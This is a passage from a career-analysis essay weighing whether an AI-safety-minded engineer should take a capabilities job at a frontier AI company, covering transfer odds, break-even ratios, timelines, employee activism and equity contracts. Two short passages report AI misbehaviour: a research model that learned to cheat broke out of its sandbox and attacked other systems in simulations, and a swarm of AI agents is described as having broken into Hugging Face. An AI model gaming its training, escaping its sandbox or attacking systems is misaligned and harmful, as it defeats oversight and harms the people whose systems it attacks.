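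Two years in pretraining would mostly make the engineer a better iterator. That was a fairly safe choice in 2024, when MATS found in *Talent needs of technical AI safety teams* that frontier companies wanted experienced iterators to clear a backlog of experiments. Teichman (2026) updated that work for MATS in *AI Safety Talent Needs in 2026*, using 23 interviews with hiring managers, research leads and funders. The interviewees still preferred iterators, but organisations expected to need fewer junior people for technical execution within two to five years. Most technical organisations also thought connectors would become more valuable within two years. Kidd disagrees with Teichman's interviewees about which type will gain the most value, but neither expects it to be the junior iterator.

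Teichman also asked which skills were missing. Employers wanted people who could find their way around a large production codebase, understand unfamiliar infrastructure quickly and coordinate with other teams. Either of the engineer's offers would teach her these skills. Employers had the most trouble finding people with research taste, the judgement to pick promising questions and set priorities without constant guidance. An engineer who designs pretraining experiments gets some practice at this, though on questions about performance. One who keeps the training cluster running or builds features for the coding product gets much less practice.

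Employers also need proof, and Teichman found that they relied above all on having worked with a candidate or on a strong recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. Two years at a frontier company would give the engineer such a recommendation only if someone safety teams trust saw her work up close. Kidd thought applicants also needed a finished piece of research with their name on it. The engineer would struggle to produce one in a pretraining job, since companies keep most of that work confidential.

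In a survey that Barnes and Benjamin Todd ran for 80,000 Hours, AI safety hiring managers said the hardest people to hire were chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI (Barnes, 2025, *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*). *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, a spring 2026 review of the published evidence, adds research managers, senior operations staff, and information security experts to the list. According to one analysis it cites, nearly half of the openings at AI companies on 80,000 Hours' job board called for security skills.

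A frontier company can teach some of these skills, but mostly in jobs other than pretraining. The reviewer noted, from anecdotal evidence, that organisations hiring senior operations staff mostly find either committed junior people or experienced people who don't share their aims. Someone who worries about AI and spends several years helping to run a fast-growing company could fill that gap, if they still cared about safety by then. A product role might therefore build scarcer skills than a capabilities role. But people can also learn these skills elsewhere, and Barnes's respondents repeatedly recommended start-ups for both operations and engineering experience.

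### Moving to a safety team inside the company

The best evidence that people can move into safety from another job at the same company concerns implementation jobs. Teichman found that frontier companies separate safety research, which tests new ideas, from implementation, which builds those ideas into the models customers use. An implementation engineer might have to reduce harmful answers without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. Nobody can practise this outside a frontier company, and the companies fill these jobs largely with their existing engineers, who already know the systems. Candidates from external fellowships have a better chance at research jobs, particularly if they have specific expertise, such as in evaluating language models.

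So a fallback job offers something no fellowship can, but for a narrower purpose than many applicants have in mind. It would help the engineer move into implementation work at the same company. Those posts also need senior software engineering skills that usually take years in industry to develop, and she is 27. The job would help her less in joining a team that studies deception in models, where her lack of a research record would still count against her.

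No frontier company appears to publish how many people move from capabilities or product teams to safety teams, or on what terms. An outsider therefore can't tell whether one in five of those who want to move succeed, or one in fifty. The engineer can ask the recruiter how many members of the safety team came from elsewhere in the company last year, how long a new employee must wait before transferring, and whether her manager could block the move. She should ask the safety team the same questions, since the recruiter wants her to take the job.

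Publicly known moves involve senior people and go in several directions. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, directed the scaling of its language models before he co-led its Superalignment team. *Top OpenAI catastrophic risk official steps down abruptly* records that John Schulman, OpenAI's alignment lead, went to Anthropic and then to Thinking Machines, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former technology chief, and that Lilian Weng, OpenAI's safety lead, also joined Thinking Machines. Andrea Vallone moved from safety research at OpenAI to Anthropic's alignment team, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Vallone's move shows that a company will hire a rival's safety researcher, but that doesn't help someone who has never done safety research. Of these moves, only Sutskever's was from capabilities to safety, and as a co-founder he didn't need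 a hiring manager's permission.

The team she hopes to join may also disappear. OpenAI seems to have formed its Mission Alignment team in September 2024. Ropek (2026) reported in *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* that by February 2026 the company had disbanded the team and assigned its members to other roles. Someone who joined OpenAI when the team formed, planning to transfer to it after two years, could not have done so.

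The largest known move of staff into protective work happened at Anthropic. In early April 2026, its security team began a company-wide effort to strengthen its defences, partly because its Mythos model had become an attractive target for well-resourced attackers. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Some researchers also temporarily left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security.

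This episode is weak evidence that the engineer's plan would work. Anthropic ordered the moves, set strict criteria for each team to meet before returning to its earlier work, and found that most teams had met them by early summer. None of the product engineers was reassigned to alignment research. Better security can reduce risk by keeping model weights from being stolen, but reliability and privacy would matter to any company with customers. The episode shows that a company can move product engineers to protective work very quickly when its leaders think the danger is urgent, but not that an engineer who asks to stay there will be allowed to.

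The same document suggests that some capabilities jobs already contain safety work. Anthropic has found that faulty training environments, especially those in which a model can or must cheat to succeed, contribute disproportionately to misbehaviour. In April it froze changes to its reinforcement learning environments for about a month and asked the people who built them to test and repair them. It flagged more than 10% of those in use. To study the effects of such faults, researchers deliberately trained a large model on 80 environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In cybersecurity simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. None of the production models that Anthropic put through the same simulations misbehaved as badly.

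An engineer who builds training environments that are hard to cheat may make a model safer without changing teams. She would also make it more capable, since a model that learns to cheat on a task has not learned to do it. For someone worried about accelerating AI, the safety benefit makes the job better, but it is still not a safety role.

Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in July 2025 that he often meets people who think they should join a frontier company because they care about safety. He thought this was "probably better than nothing in general" but that they could do much better with a plan. He said most people who improve safety at DeepMind do it by supporting a few senior colleagues who deal with the rest of the company. These supporters show that a technique works, make it cheaper, or write the code so that decision-makers only have to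 accept it. His part of the company had also set up a small engineering team to speed up everyone's safety research, and he thought it had been very effective.

Nanda was mainly describing people who already work on safety, so his advice is only indirect support for taking a fallback job. But an engineer without a research record could be useful on the kind of engineering team he described. To plan for joining such a team, she could find out whether her prospective employer has one, what its members did before, and who there would look at her work.

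### What the trade has to pay

Suppose the engineer has a 20% chance of eventually doing three years of safety work if she turns the offer down, and a 30% chance if she spends two years in pretraining first. Taking the job raises her chance by 10 percentage points, which adds an average of 0.3 years of safety work, but she also does two years of capabilities work. Two divided by 0.3 is about 6.7, so the job does more good than harm only if a year of safety work does more than about 6.7 times as much good as a year of capabilities work does harm.

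For other assumptions, let C be the years of capabilities work, S the years of safety work that might follow, and p the increase in the chance of doing them. The good done by a safety year must exceed the harm done by a capabilities year by a factor of at least:

C / (p × S)

Kidd has given the most explicit estimate of that factor. His best guess was a break-even ratio of one new safety researcher to a hundred new capabilities researchers, though he added that 1 to 10 wasn't crazy. If their careers last equally long, one safety year offsets between 10 and 100 capabilities years, and the engineer's trade is worth making across that range. At 100, it would be worth making even if the job raised her chances by less than one percentage point.

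In 2023, Kidd valued one safety researcher at five to ten capabilities researchers. The verdict on the engineer's plan is less clear in that range, because it would do net harm at five and net good at ten. Kidd didn't need to exaggerate to defend MATS, though. It has eight alumni in safety roles for each one in capabilities, so it does good on balance if a safety researcher offsets more than an eighth of a capabilities researcher. The engineer's plan yields only about 0.15 safety years for each capabilities year, so it needs a much higher ratio to do good.

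Wiblin argued to Mowshowitz that an extra person adds proportionally more to the smaller field, which supports a high ratio. If ten times as many people work on capabilities as on safety, one extra safety researcher would count for ten extra capabilities researchers. But this assumes that a 1% increase in either workforce matters equally, which is open to doubt.

People who think most safety research achieves little would use a much lower number. Remmelt, who thinks safety researchers at frontier companies do more harm than good, would put it below zero, and then no increase in the engineer's chances could justify the job. A milder version of this view distinguishes research that will still work on systems far more capable than people from research that only makes today's models behave well. If the second kind mainly makes models fit to sell, it counts as capabilities work. An engineer who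 holds that view should include only the first kind in S, and a frontier company might offer her very little of it.

Nanda thinks good safety work usually makes models more useful, because it aims to get them to do what people want. He judges a piece of work by whether it advances safety more than it advances general capabilities. He would probably count the implementation jobs that the internal route leads to as safety work, while a critic of the first sort might not. The engineer and her critics could agree on every probability in the example and still disagree about whether she had reached safety work.

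If the company would have filled the pretraining post anyway, her two years there do less harm. But her safety years also do less good if a colleague would have transferred in her place. Replaceability therefore strengthens the case for taking the job only if safety posts are harder to fill than capabilities posts. External hiring managers say they leave posts open, which suggests that safety posts are harder to fill, but this may not be true of an internal vacancy that many engineers could take.

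The other adjustment is to the 10 points. No published evidence supports that figure. It is a placeholder for the missing transfer rate and for whatever the job adds to the engineer's chances of safety work elsewhere. If she might lose her commitment to safety on the job, she should lower the figure to account for that, and it could become negative.

### How short timelines change the sum

If the engineer starts at the beginning of 2027 and leaves at the end of 2028, her years of safety work run from the start of 2029 until AI progress makes further human safety research pointless. The table holds the 10-point increase fixed and varies the date when that research becomes pointless.

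| Useful safety work ends at the end of | Safety years after the job | Factor by which a safety year must outweigh a capabilities year | Increase in her chances needed if the factor is 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 0 | No factor is enough | No increase is enough |
| 2029 | 1 | 20 | 20 points |
| 2031 | 3 | 6.7 | 6.7 points |
| 2033 | 5 | 4 | 4 points |
| 2038 | 10 | 2 | 2 points |

Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that he planned around 2033 as his central estimate for artificial general intelligence, following the forecasting site Metaculus, which he recalled giving a 20% chance by 2028. If it arrives in 2033, taking the fallback job looks worthwhile even at his 2023 valuation of a safety researcher. Kidd also argued for giving earlier dates extra weight, since a sudden arrival would leave less time for research and policy and so might be more dangerous. The fallback job is least worthwhile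 if one of those earlier dates proves right.

The engineer's plan looks worse if we use Jack Clark's estimate of a 60% chance of automated AI research by the end of 2028. If that automation would end useful safety work, which would otherwise last until 2033, then making the move gives her an expected two years of safety work (40% of five years), and the factor she needs rises to 10. Her plan is then only just worthwhile at the lower end of Kidd's current range.

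Automated research might not end human safety work, though. Kidd thought the field's main strategy was to have AI systems do much of the alignment research, as Cotton-Barratt hoped, with people directing them. This would give the engineer more years of safety work, but that work would depend more on research taste and management than on the technical execution that junior staff mostly learn.

Working at a frontier company when AI research becomes automated might itself be valuable, since the company could reassign an employee overnight, as Anthropic did with its product engineers. This is one reason to take the job if timelines are short. But she would still be relying on the company to recognise the danger and choose the right work for her.

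Todd thinks there is still time to invest in a good position on all but the shortest timelines, according to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of his May 2026 interview. For a fallback job, the length of the stay matters a great deal. If the engineer learned half as much in one year as in two, one year would raise her chances by five points and leave her four years before the end of 2031. She would need a factor of five, compared with 6.7 for the two-year plan. She probably learns fastest at the start, which strengthens the case for a short stay. But companies may expect new staff to spend a year or more in a role before transferring.

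### Other ways to gain the same skills

The estimates so far assume that the engineer's alternative gives her a 20% chance of doing safety work later. If a better alternative gave her a 27% chance, the frontier job would add only three percentage points. Two years of capabilities work would then add an expected 0.09 years of safety work, and the factor needed would rise to about 22. Finding a good alternative weakens the case for the job as much as short timelines do.

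**An ordinary software or machine learning job.** The production skills that employers told Teichman they lacked are common in large software companies. Nick Joseph of Anthropic said much the same about engineers, as did Barnes's respondents about start-ups. An ordinary job wouldn't teach an engineer to train very large models or put her in line for internal hiring at a frontier company, but it might leave her freer to publish. Barnes's respondents strongly urged applicants to work in public, and Kidd said that much excellent interpretability research uses openly available models a little behind the frontier. He thought that research on supervising models stronger than the supervisor gains more from new models. An engineer aiming at interpretability could therefore build a record in her spare time without working at a frontier company.

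Several of Barnes's respondents thought that one to three years building a relevant skill, plus a short course or fellowship, could be enough for jobs outside technical research.

Wiblin asked Nanda whether this was a bad time to spend four to six years on a doctorate. Nanda, who doesn't have one, said the question was complicated, but that it was a mistake to think students must finish. He treats a doctorate as a place to learn, and thinks a student who gets a good research job should usually leave. He had persuaded Josh Engels to quit a doctorate in interpretability a few years early and join his team. A doctorate gives people more freedom to come up with their own research programmes, which would help someone who wants to be a connector, but engineering is harder to learn there than in industry. Nanda also warned that famous supervisors are often the worst, because they have no time for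 their students.

Kidd advised many people to stay in academia, and said that trainees who came to MATS with research experience did much better on average. If the engineer enrols in a doctorate intending to leave when a safety team offers her a job, she need not spend longer in it than she would in the fallback job. The doctorate also gives her research taste and a published record, which the job may not.

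**A government institute.** 80,000 Hours notes that bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute offer research and governance roles, and that staff there can build many of the same skills as at a company. The institutes can't match company pay, so they have more trouble recruiting, and she may find it easier to get hired. A job there would usually be a safety role already, so it would end the search. A government post less directly related to safety could also be useful, because people who understand both the technology and policy are in short supply. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* warns that some government posts require citizenship, security clearance or a particular degree.

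**A further fellowship.** *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* estimates that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish in 2026 alone, so a fellowship distinguishes a candidate less than it once did. Fellowships are also hard to get, and many accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even the best assessment methods predict job performance only moderately well, similar programmes select for different things, and reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each. Several rejections are therefore weaker evidence about an engineer than they seem.

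The main benefit of a fellowship is a trusted mentor's recommendation, which employers told Teichman they valued most. Some of them also found three-month projects too short to show whether someone could work independently, so a programme with a long extension is a better choice. Even with a distinguished mentor, a fellowship doesn't guarantee a safety job. Wiblin mentioned in his 80,000 Hours interview with Nanda that, of about 50 people Nanda had mentored in four years, seven were doing important work at frontier companies and several more were in government or regulatory roles. The engineer has already completed one fellowship, and a second would probably add less.

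Her best guide is the feedback from the two teams that took her to the final interview round. If they doubted her research judgement, a doctorate or a long fellowship would address that better than a pretraining job. If they wanted a stronger engineer, an ordinary company could train her while speeding up AI development much less. If they had nobody free to supervise her, more training of any kind may be wasted and she should keep applying. The frontier job has a clear advantage only if they wanted experience of training very large models, or if she ultimately wants to do implementation work at the company making the offer.

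## Whether ordinary employees can change what a company does

An engineer who never reaches a safety team could still do some good by changing how her company behaves. She could try to persuade colleagues and managers, refuse a task, sign a letter with other staff, warn people outside, or resign. Most of these work only if the company minds losing her, which complicates the usual defence of fallback jobs, that someone else would do the work anyway. If the company could replace her within weeks, her work hardly speeds up AI, but her refusal to do it hardly slows AI either. The harder she is to replace, the more weight her objections carry, but the more her work has helped bring powerful AI closer.

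Employees who are easy to replace individually can still influence a company in two ways. They can act together, since the company may be unable to replace them all at once, and they can speak publicly, since they may know something that outsiders need to hear.

### When staff brought back the chief executive

Employees at a frontier AI company showed their power most clearly when they defeated a board's attempt to restrain the company's leader. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board voted to dismiss Sam Altman for alleged dishonesty, and employees threatened to leave. According to 80,000 Hours, Altman appeared willing to take them to Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, where they would no longer be bound to the nonprofit's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits everyone. Altman regained control and the board was replaced.

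The board had the formal authority, but the staff won because there were a lot of them, the company was worth little without them, and they had somewhere else to go. Threatening to quit is also much easier when you expect to keep the same boss and colleagues. Outsiders couldn't have won without the staff, and a product engineer's threat probably counted for about as much as a safety researcher's.

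Most of the employees sided against the board, and they may have had good reasons. Some may have thought the board was wrong about Altman, and others may just have wanted to keep the company together. But an engineer who joins in the hope of making a company more careful would be one person in a workforce that can overrule its board, and most of her colleagues may not share her fears.

### Two protests at Google

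Google's staff have protested against military contracts. The engineer's worry is different, but she could use the same methods. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that used AI to analyse drone footage, and several resigned. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that Google abandoned the project. The protest also led Google to adopt principles that limited its military AI work, according to Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026).

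The employees' victory lasted until February 2025, when Google removed its pledge to avoid building weapons or surveillance technologies. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, co-wrote a post that attributed the change to global competition for leadership in AI. Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International condemned the change, with no apparent effect.

On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including more than 20 directors, senior directors and vice presidents, asked chief executive Sundar Pichai to refuse classified military work. They argued that Google couldn't know how the military used its models on secret networks. Google signed a contract the same day that allows the Pentagon to use its models for "any lawful government purpose". The contract says the system isn't intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight.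 A lawyer quoted in The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* thought this wording had no legal force.

The 2018 petition had more than six times as many signatures, which may explain part of the difference. The senior people who signed in 2026 didn't make up for the smaller number. But I suspect that how much the company stood to lose by giving in mattered more.

In 2018 Google could drop one contract and lose little. By 2026 it was competing with Amazon and Microsoft for defence work, and the Pentagon named it among eight companies in agreements on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026). Refusing would have lost Google that business without keeping AI off those networks. It might also have brought retaliation, since the Pentagon had already labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" for refusing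 to allow its models to be used for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits* reported that nearly a thousand employees had urged the two companies to refuse the same uses. Both companies made classified deals anyway. Anthropic did hold out, but its leadership had taken that position itself.

### Persuading and refusing

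Alex Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, tried to stop Google's Pentagon deal by talking to the people in charge. *Why I Left Google DeepMind* describes how he raised the matter with Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, over lunch, and wrote a framework that nobody evaluated. Dean was sympathetic and had signed a court brief supporting Anthropic in its dispute with the Pentagon. Senior managers had also insisted that Google wouldn't give in. Google signed the deal, and Turner left. If Dean's sympathy wasn't enough, a new engineer on a coding product would need either a much better way to influence the decision or a request that was much easier for the company to grant.

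OpenAI employees won commitments about the company's political activities, but they seem to have asked for something the company could grant without giving up a product or a contract. 80,000 Hours doesn't say how many employees were involved or how senior they were. Some of them also spoke publicly, so private persuasion may not fully explain the result.

80,000 Hours thinks that speaking up often makes no difference and sometimes backfires. An employee who argues badly for caution may convince her colleagues that the case for it is weak. The charity is more hopeful about smaller companies. It advises employees to be selective about which issues they raise, because raising some of them will hurt their chances of promotion.

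Refusing a task leaves even less of a trace. There seems to be no well-known case of a frontier company changing its plans because an engineer declined capabilities work. People may well refuse, but a manager can give the task to someone else without anyone outside hearing about it. The same would probably happen if the engineer refused, unless she had a rare skill or her whole team refused with her.

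Job candidates can refuse too, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks this can change what companies do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have mentioned it, though he has an obvious interest in believing this. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz likes the idea but worries that candidates might name a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead its rivals about what attracts recruits. If Amodei is even partly right, the engineer could put some pressure on the company by declining its offer and explaining why, which she can't do once she has accepted.

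### A letter the chief executives could sign

On 28 July 2026, employees of several frontier companies published a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). It warned that AI could soon advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The website lists 1,171 signatories, and Fortune (2026) counted more than 1,200.

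The signatories asked the government for the ability to slow down, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet, which made it easy for their employers to agree. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that Amodei signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Gold (2026), in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI issued supportive statements and that Meta declined to comment. In a statement quoted in Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI wrote that AI development may one day accelerate so much that the world will need to pace it. The signatories disagreed among themselves. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but he preferred a plan to a panicked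 response in a crisis.

In September, Amodei called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, outside experts who get access much like an employee's. OpenAI made the same commitment, and the White House backed similar steps in a voluntary accord with the industry. On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reported that dozens of technical staff had moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others would follow, but La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo* reported that more than 100 capabilities staff had already moved.

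It is hard to give the letter much credit for this. Amodei linked to it and borrowed its title, but he said he had been convinced by AI's faster progress since about the summer and by the July attack, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack had also prompted politicians to act before the letter appeared. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, an article hostile to the campaign, dates two bills in Congress to 23 July, five days before the letter, and one sponsor cited the attack.

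The measures are also limited. Amodei calls Anthropic's voluntary steps experiments, and Mowshowitz says that evaluators have not received the full access they were promised. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), Rodriguez argues that no company wants to slow down first, because each week of delay gives rivals a chance to win customers, investors and researchers with a better model. Axios had described the same problem in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), published the week the letter came out.

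Rank probably mattered more than numbers, since the chief executive who delayed a model had signed too. An ordinary engineer's name was one in more than a thousand, and she risked little by adding it when her boss had also signed. But leaders may have learned something useful from the numbers. OpenAI's staff had shown in 2023 that they could overturn a decision they disliked, so a chief executive considering a delay has reason to want to know whether employees will accept it. Outsiders can't supply that information. They had called for a pause as early as 2023, and Amodei writes that the idea made little sense then because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from such weak models. By his account, he changed his mind because of the models, and it isn't clear that a letter from outsiders in July 2026 would have been any less effective.

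### Resigning and warning outsiders

Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, were about as senior as safety researchers can be when they resigned in May 2024. Their resignations didn't get the team the computing power it had been promised, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

A safety researcher who quits in protest reduces the safety work she wanted more of, whereas a pretraining engineer who does so at least withholds work the company wants, although it may soon find a replacement. Neither resignation does much to the company by itself, so the effect depends largely on what the person says afterwards and who listens.

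The public did learn from the departures that a promise about safety had reportedly been broken, which outsiders could hardly have found out alone. Public anger that spring also pushed OpenAI to stop using exit agreements that barred former staff from criticising it. In June, thirteen current and former employees, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published a letter calling for better protection for whistleblowers (Robins-Early, *OpenAI and Google DeepMind workers warn of AI industry risks*). Axios' *Open letters won't slow the AI juggernaut* predicted that the letter would achieve as little as earlier ones. For two years, that prediction was right about the speed of AI development.

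Resignations over Google's military contracts have had no visible effect on the contracts so far. *'Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass'* (Collins, 2026) reports that a director left in June 2026. Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, complained in April that managers answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust the leadership. *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reports that she resigned in October. Google was still taking part in the agreements later that month.

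Some people who leave achieve more elsewhere. Seven OpenAI employees left in 2021 to start Anthropic, partly because of disagreements about safety. 80,000 Hours thinks that Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy, which set out how it would manage the risks of more powerful models, seems to have influenced OpenAI and DeepMind to write similar policies. If so, those departures changed OpenAI by giving it a competitor. Few engineers could found a frontier company, though, and critics of the race to build AI would consider another competitor harmful. On a smaller scale, Steven Adler left OpenAI with a public message about its conduct and now helps lead Guidelight AI Standards, one of the two nonprofits that helped organise *Pacing the Frontier*.

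### The argument for a few people staying

In his January 2025 essay *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research imagined a reckless company where only ten employees are really worried about AI systems working against human control. He argued that ten thoughtful people could still reduce the danger substantially, so every major developer should have at least a few such employees.

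Commenters on the essay doubted that ten typical safety researchers would get much done in a rushed company, and one defender conceded that some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Another commenter worried that a company might come to see such people as troublemakers and stop hiring them. In the comments, Shlegeris doesn't apply the argument to Anthropic, because he thinks many people there would already try to put reasonable safety measures in place, so one more would add less.

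The essay's argument gives the engineer limited support, because the ten people in it work on safety and she would work on pretraining or a coding product. It would support her most at a company with hardly any safety staff, if she could realistically become one of them, but 80,000 Hours tells people not to help such companies.

### Failures that nobody hears about

The known cases probably make employees look more influential than they are. When a company grants a request, staff can point to it, and an organisation that encourages insiders to speak up has a reason to repeat the story. Failures usually go unseen, as when a manager says no or staff abandon a draft letter after twenty people sign it. Shlegeris has talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employer wasn't cautious enough. He says most of them have not directly criticised the company since, and that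 they left mainly because they found it unpleasant to work there and thought their research would go better elsewhere. Another commenter counted about six people who publicly called out OpenAI's recklessness as they left, so the quiet departures are probably easy to underestimate. The failure at Google in 2026 is well known partly because hundreds of people had signed their names the day the company signed the contract.

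Some successes also go unreported. An engineer who talks her team out of a risky shortcut is unlikely to write about it, and dozens of such conversations might matter more than a petition. Because nobody can count these conversations, they are a poor basis for choosing a job.

The cases support 80,000 Hours' advice to treat influence inside a company as a bonus, not a big reason to join, especially for someone junior. The engineer should judge the offer as if she would never change any decision at the company. If the job still looks worth taking, she can speak up once she gets there.

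## How pay, contracts and colleagues affect judgement

An engineer who can't count on changing her company still has to consider how much working there will affect her judgement. Pay can keep her in a job she has come to think is harmful, a contract can stop her from telling anyone why she left, and colleagues can persuade her that the job was fine all along.

### Shares that arrive later

Frontier companies pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or similar stakes in the company. A new employee typically receives a grant of shares that vest, or become hers, in instalments over several years. If she leaves, she keeps the vested shares and loses the rest. 80,000 Hours notes that such pay rewards people for staying, at least for the first few years, and that some stay longer than they think they should, an effect called "golden handcuffs".

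In late 2025 a forum commenter put Anthropic's offers to mid-level engineers and researchers at about $550,000 a year. The figure doesn't separate salary from shares, so suppose an engineer gets a salary of $300,000 and shares worth $1 million that vest evenly over four years. If the share price triples in her first two years, she will have $1.5 million in vested shares and another $1.5 million unvested. Her third year would then pay $1.05 million, including $750,000 in shares. Moving to a safety nonprofit that pays $150,000 would cost her $900,000 that year. When she joined, the same choice would have cost her $400,000 a year.

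Two years is also when she planned to leave. The rise in the share price made leaving more than twice as expensive, even if her opinion of the job hadn't changed. The price is likely to rise fastest at a company whose models are improving and selling fastest, which is also where someone worried about acceleration has the most reason to leave. If the price fell, leaving would become cheaper.

Some people leave despite the money they would give up. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old who had done pretraining research at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026. In a thread on X, he accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported that he had worked at Anthropic for four months and that shares there start to vest only after six. On the terms of the engineer's example, two more months would have brought him $125,000 in shares. According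 to Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon*, he said the money had barely affected his decision.

His case is weak evidence about how most people would act. He still has equity in OpenAI, so he probably gave up less of his wealth than a first-time employee would. People who stay for their shares don't announce it, so nobody knows how common they are compared with people who leave as he did. Mills also pointed out that other researchers who resigned over safety had worked for years first, presumably long enough for their shares to vest.

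The engineer can leave without losing her vested shares, but they can still affect what she does afterwards. Suppose she leaves after two years with $1.5 million in shares and joins an organisation that tests models. If she publishes a finding that halves the company's value, she loses $750,000, or five years' pay at $150,000. She might publish anyway, but she would have a reason to check that finding more harshly than a reassuring one. Outsiders would also struggle to judge her motives. Some would trust her warning more because it cost her money, but others would be suspicious because they believe talk of extinction is good for an AI company's business. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation".

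Giving the money away only partly solves this. An Anthropic employee wrote in the same forum discussion that the company matches staff donations of equity, three to one on up to half of their equity for fairly early employees and one to one on up to a quarter for later ones. If the engineer pledged a quarter of her shares under the later terms, charities would get twice what she gave up. They would also lose twice as much if the price fell, so she would have an unselfish reason to want the company to do well.

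Another Anthropic employee in the discussion, who held equity, doubted that the shares mattered much. This employee had argued inside the company for things that would cost it money and had never noticed thinking about the shares. To them, colleagues, a secure high-status job and the pleasure of having inside knowledge seemed much stronger influences. A commenter replied that people aren't aware of everything that sways them. That's fair, but the employee may still be right that these other influences are stronger than equity.

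### What OpenAI's leavers had to sign

Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees could lose all their vested equity, probably worth millions of dollars, if they refused to sign an exit agreement or later broke its terms. The agreement barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and even admitting that it existed was a breach. Willison (2024) quotes the Vox report that exposed the practice.

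Someone who read OpenAI's joining contract carefully could still have missed the ban on criticising the company. The contract required leavers to sign a "general release", which usually means that each side gives up legal claims against the other. According to the forum post *Articles about recent OpenAI departures*, the release people received when they quit also contained the ban, along with terms that kept the release itself confidential. They had sixty days to sign, and Daniel Kokotajlo left without signing. OpenAI could also exclude former staff from the yearly events that were their only chance to sell their equity, so even someone who had kept it might be unable to turn it into money.

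Sam Altman apologised, saying that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he hadn't known about the provision. Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly* reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told staff it dated from 2019. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* reported that documents later leaked to Vox suggested Altman had known, because he and other senior executives had signed papers containing the terms. Even if OpenAI never took back any equity, the threat could still have kept people quiet.

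On 23 May 2024 OpenAI wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed its departure papers. It also dropped the ban on criticising the company from the standard version of those papers. It released former staff from existing bans unless both sides had made the promise, according to a CNBC story carried by NBC Los Angeles. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) described those released as a majority of past employees, so some may still have been bound.

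Ordinary confidentiality duties remained. The thirteen current and former staff who published an open letter that June said confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that they accused the company of recklessness but offered few details. An engineer who hopes to warn the public one day could easily end up, like them, unable to support a serious accusation. Before accepting a job, she can ask to see the papers she would have to sign on leaving, and she could learn something even from a refusal.

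### What California law protects

California's SB 53, passed in 2025, protects some reports by staff of frontier AI developers, but only if their employment contracts come under California law. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, any of these employees is protected when she reports that the developer has violated the act. If she reports a catastrophic risk that involves no violation, she is protected only if her job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The institute thinks it is unclear exactly whose jobs qualify.

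The engineer probably wouldn't belong to the group with stronger protection, whether she took the pretraining job or the coding product job. She could safely report that her company had broken its duties under the act, but might not be safe in reporting a danger that the rules permit. A safety researcher at the same company could have more protection for the same report. This weakens the argument that capabilities staff make good whistleblowers because they see what the company keeps from its safety team.

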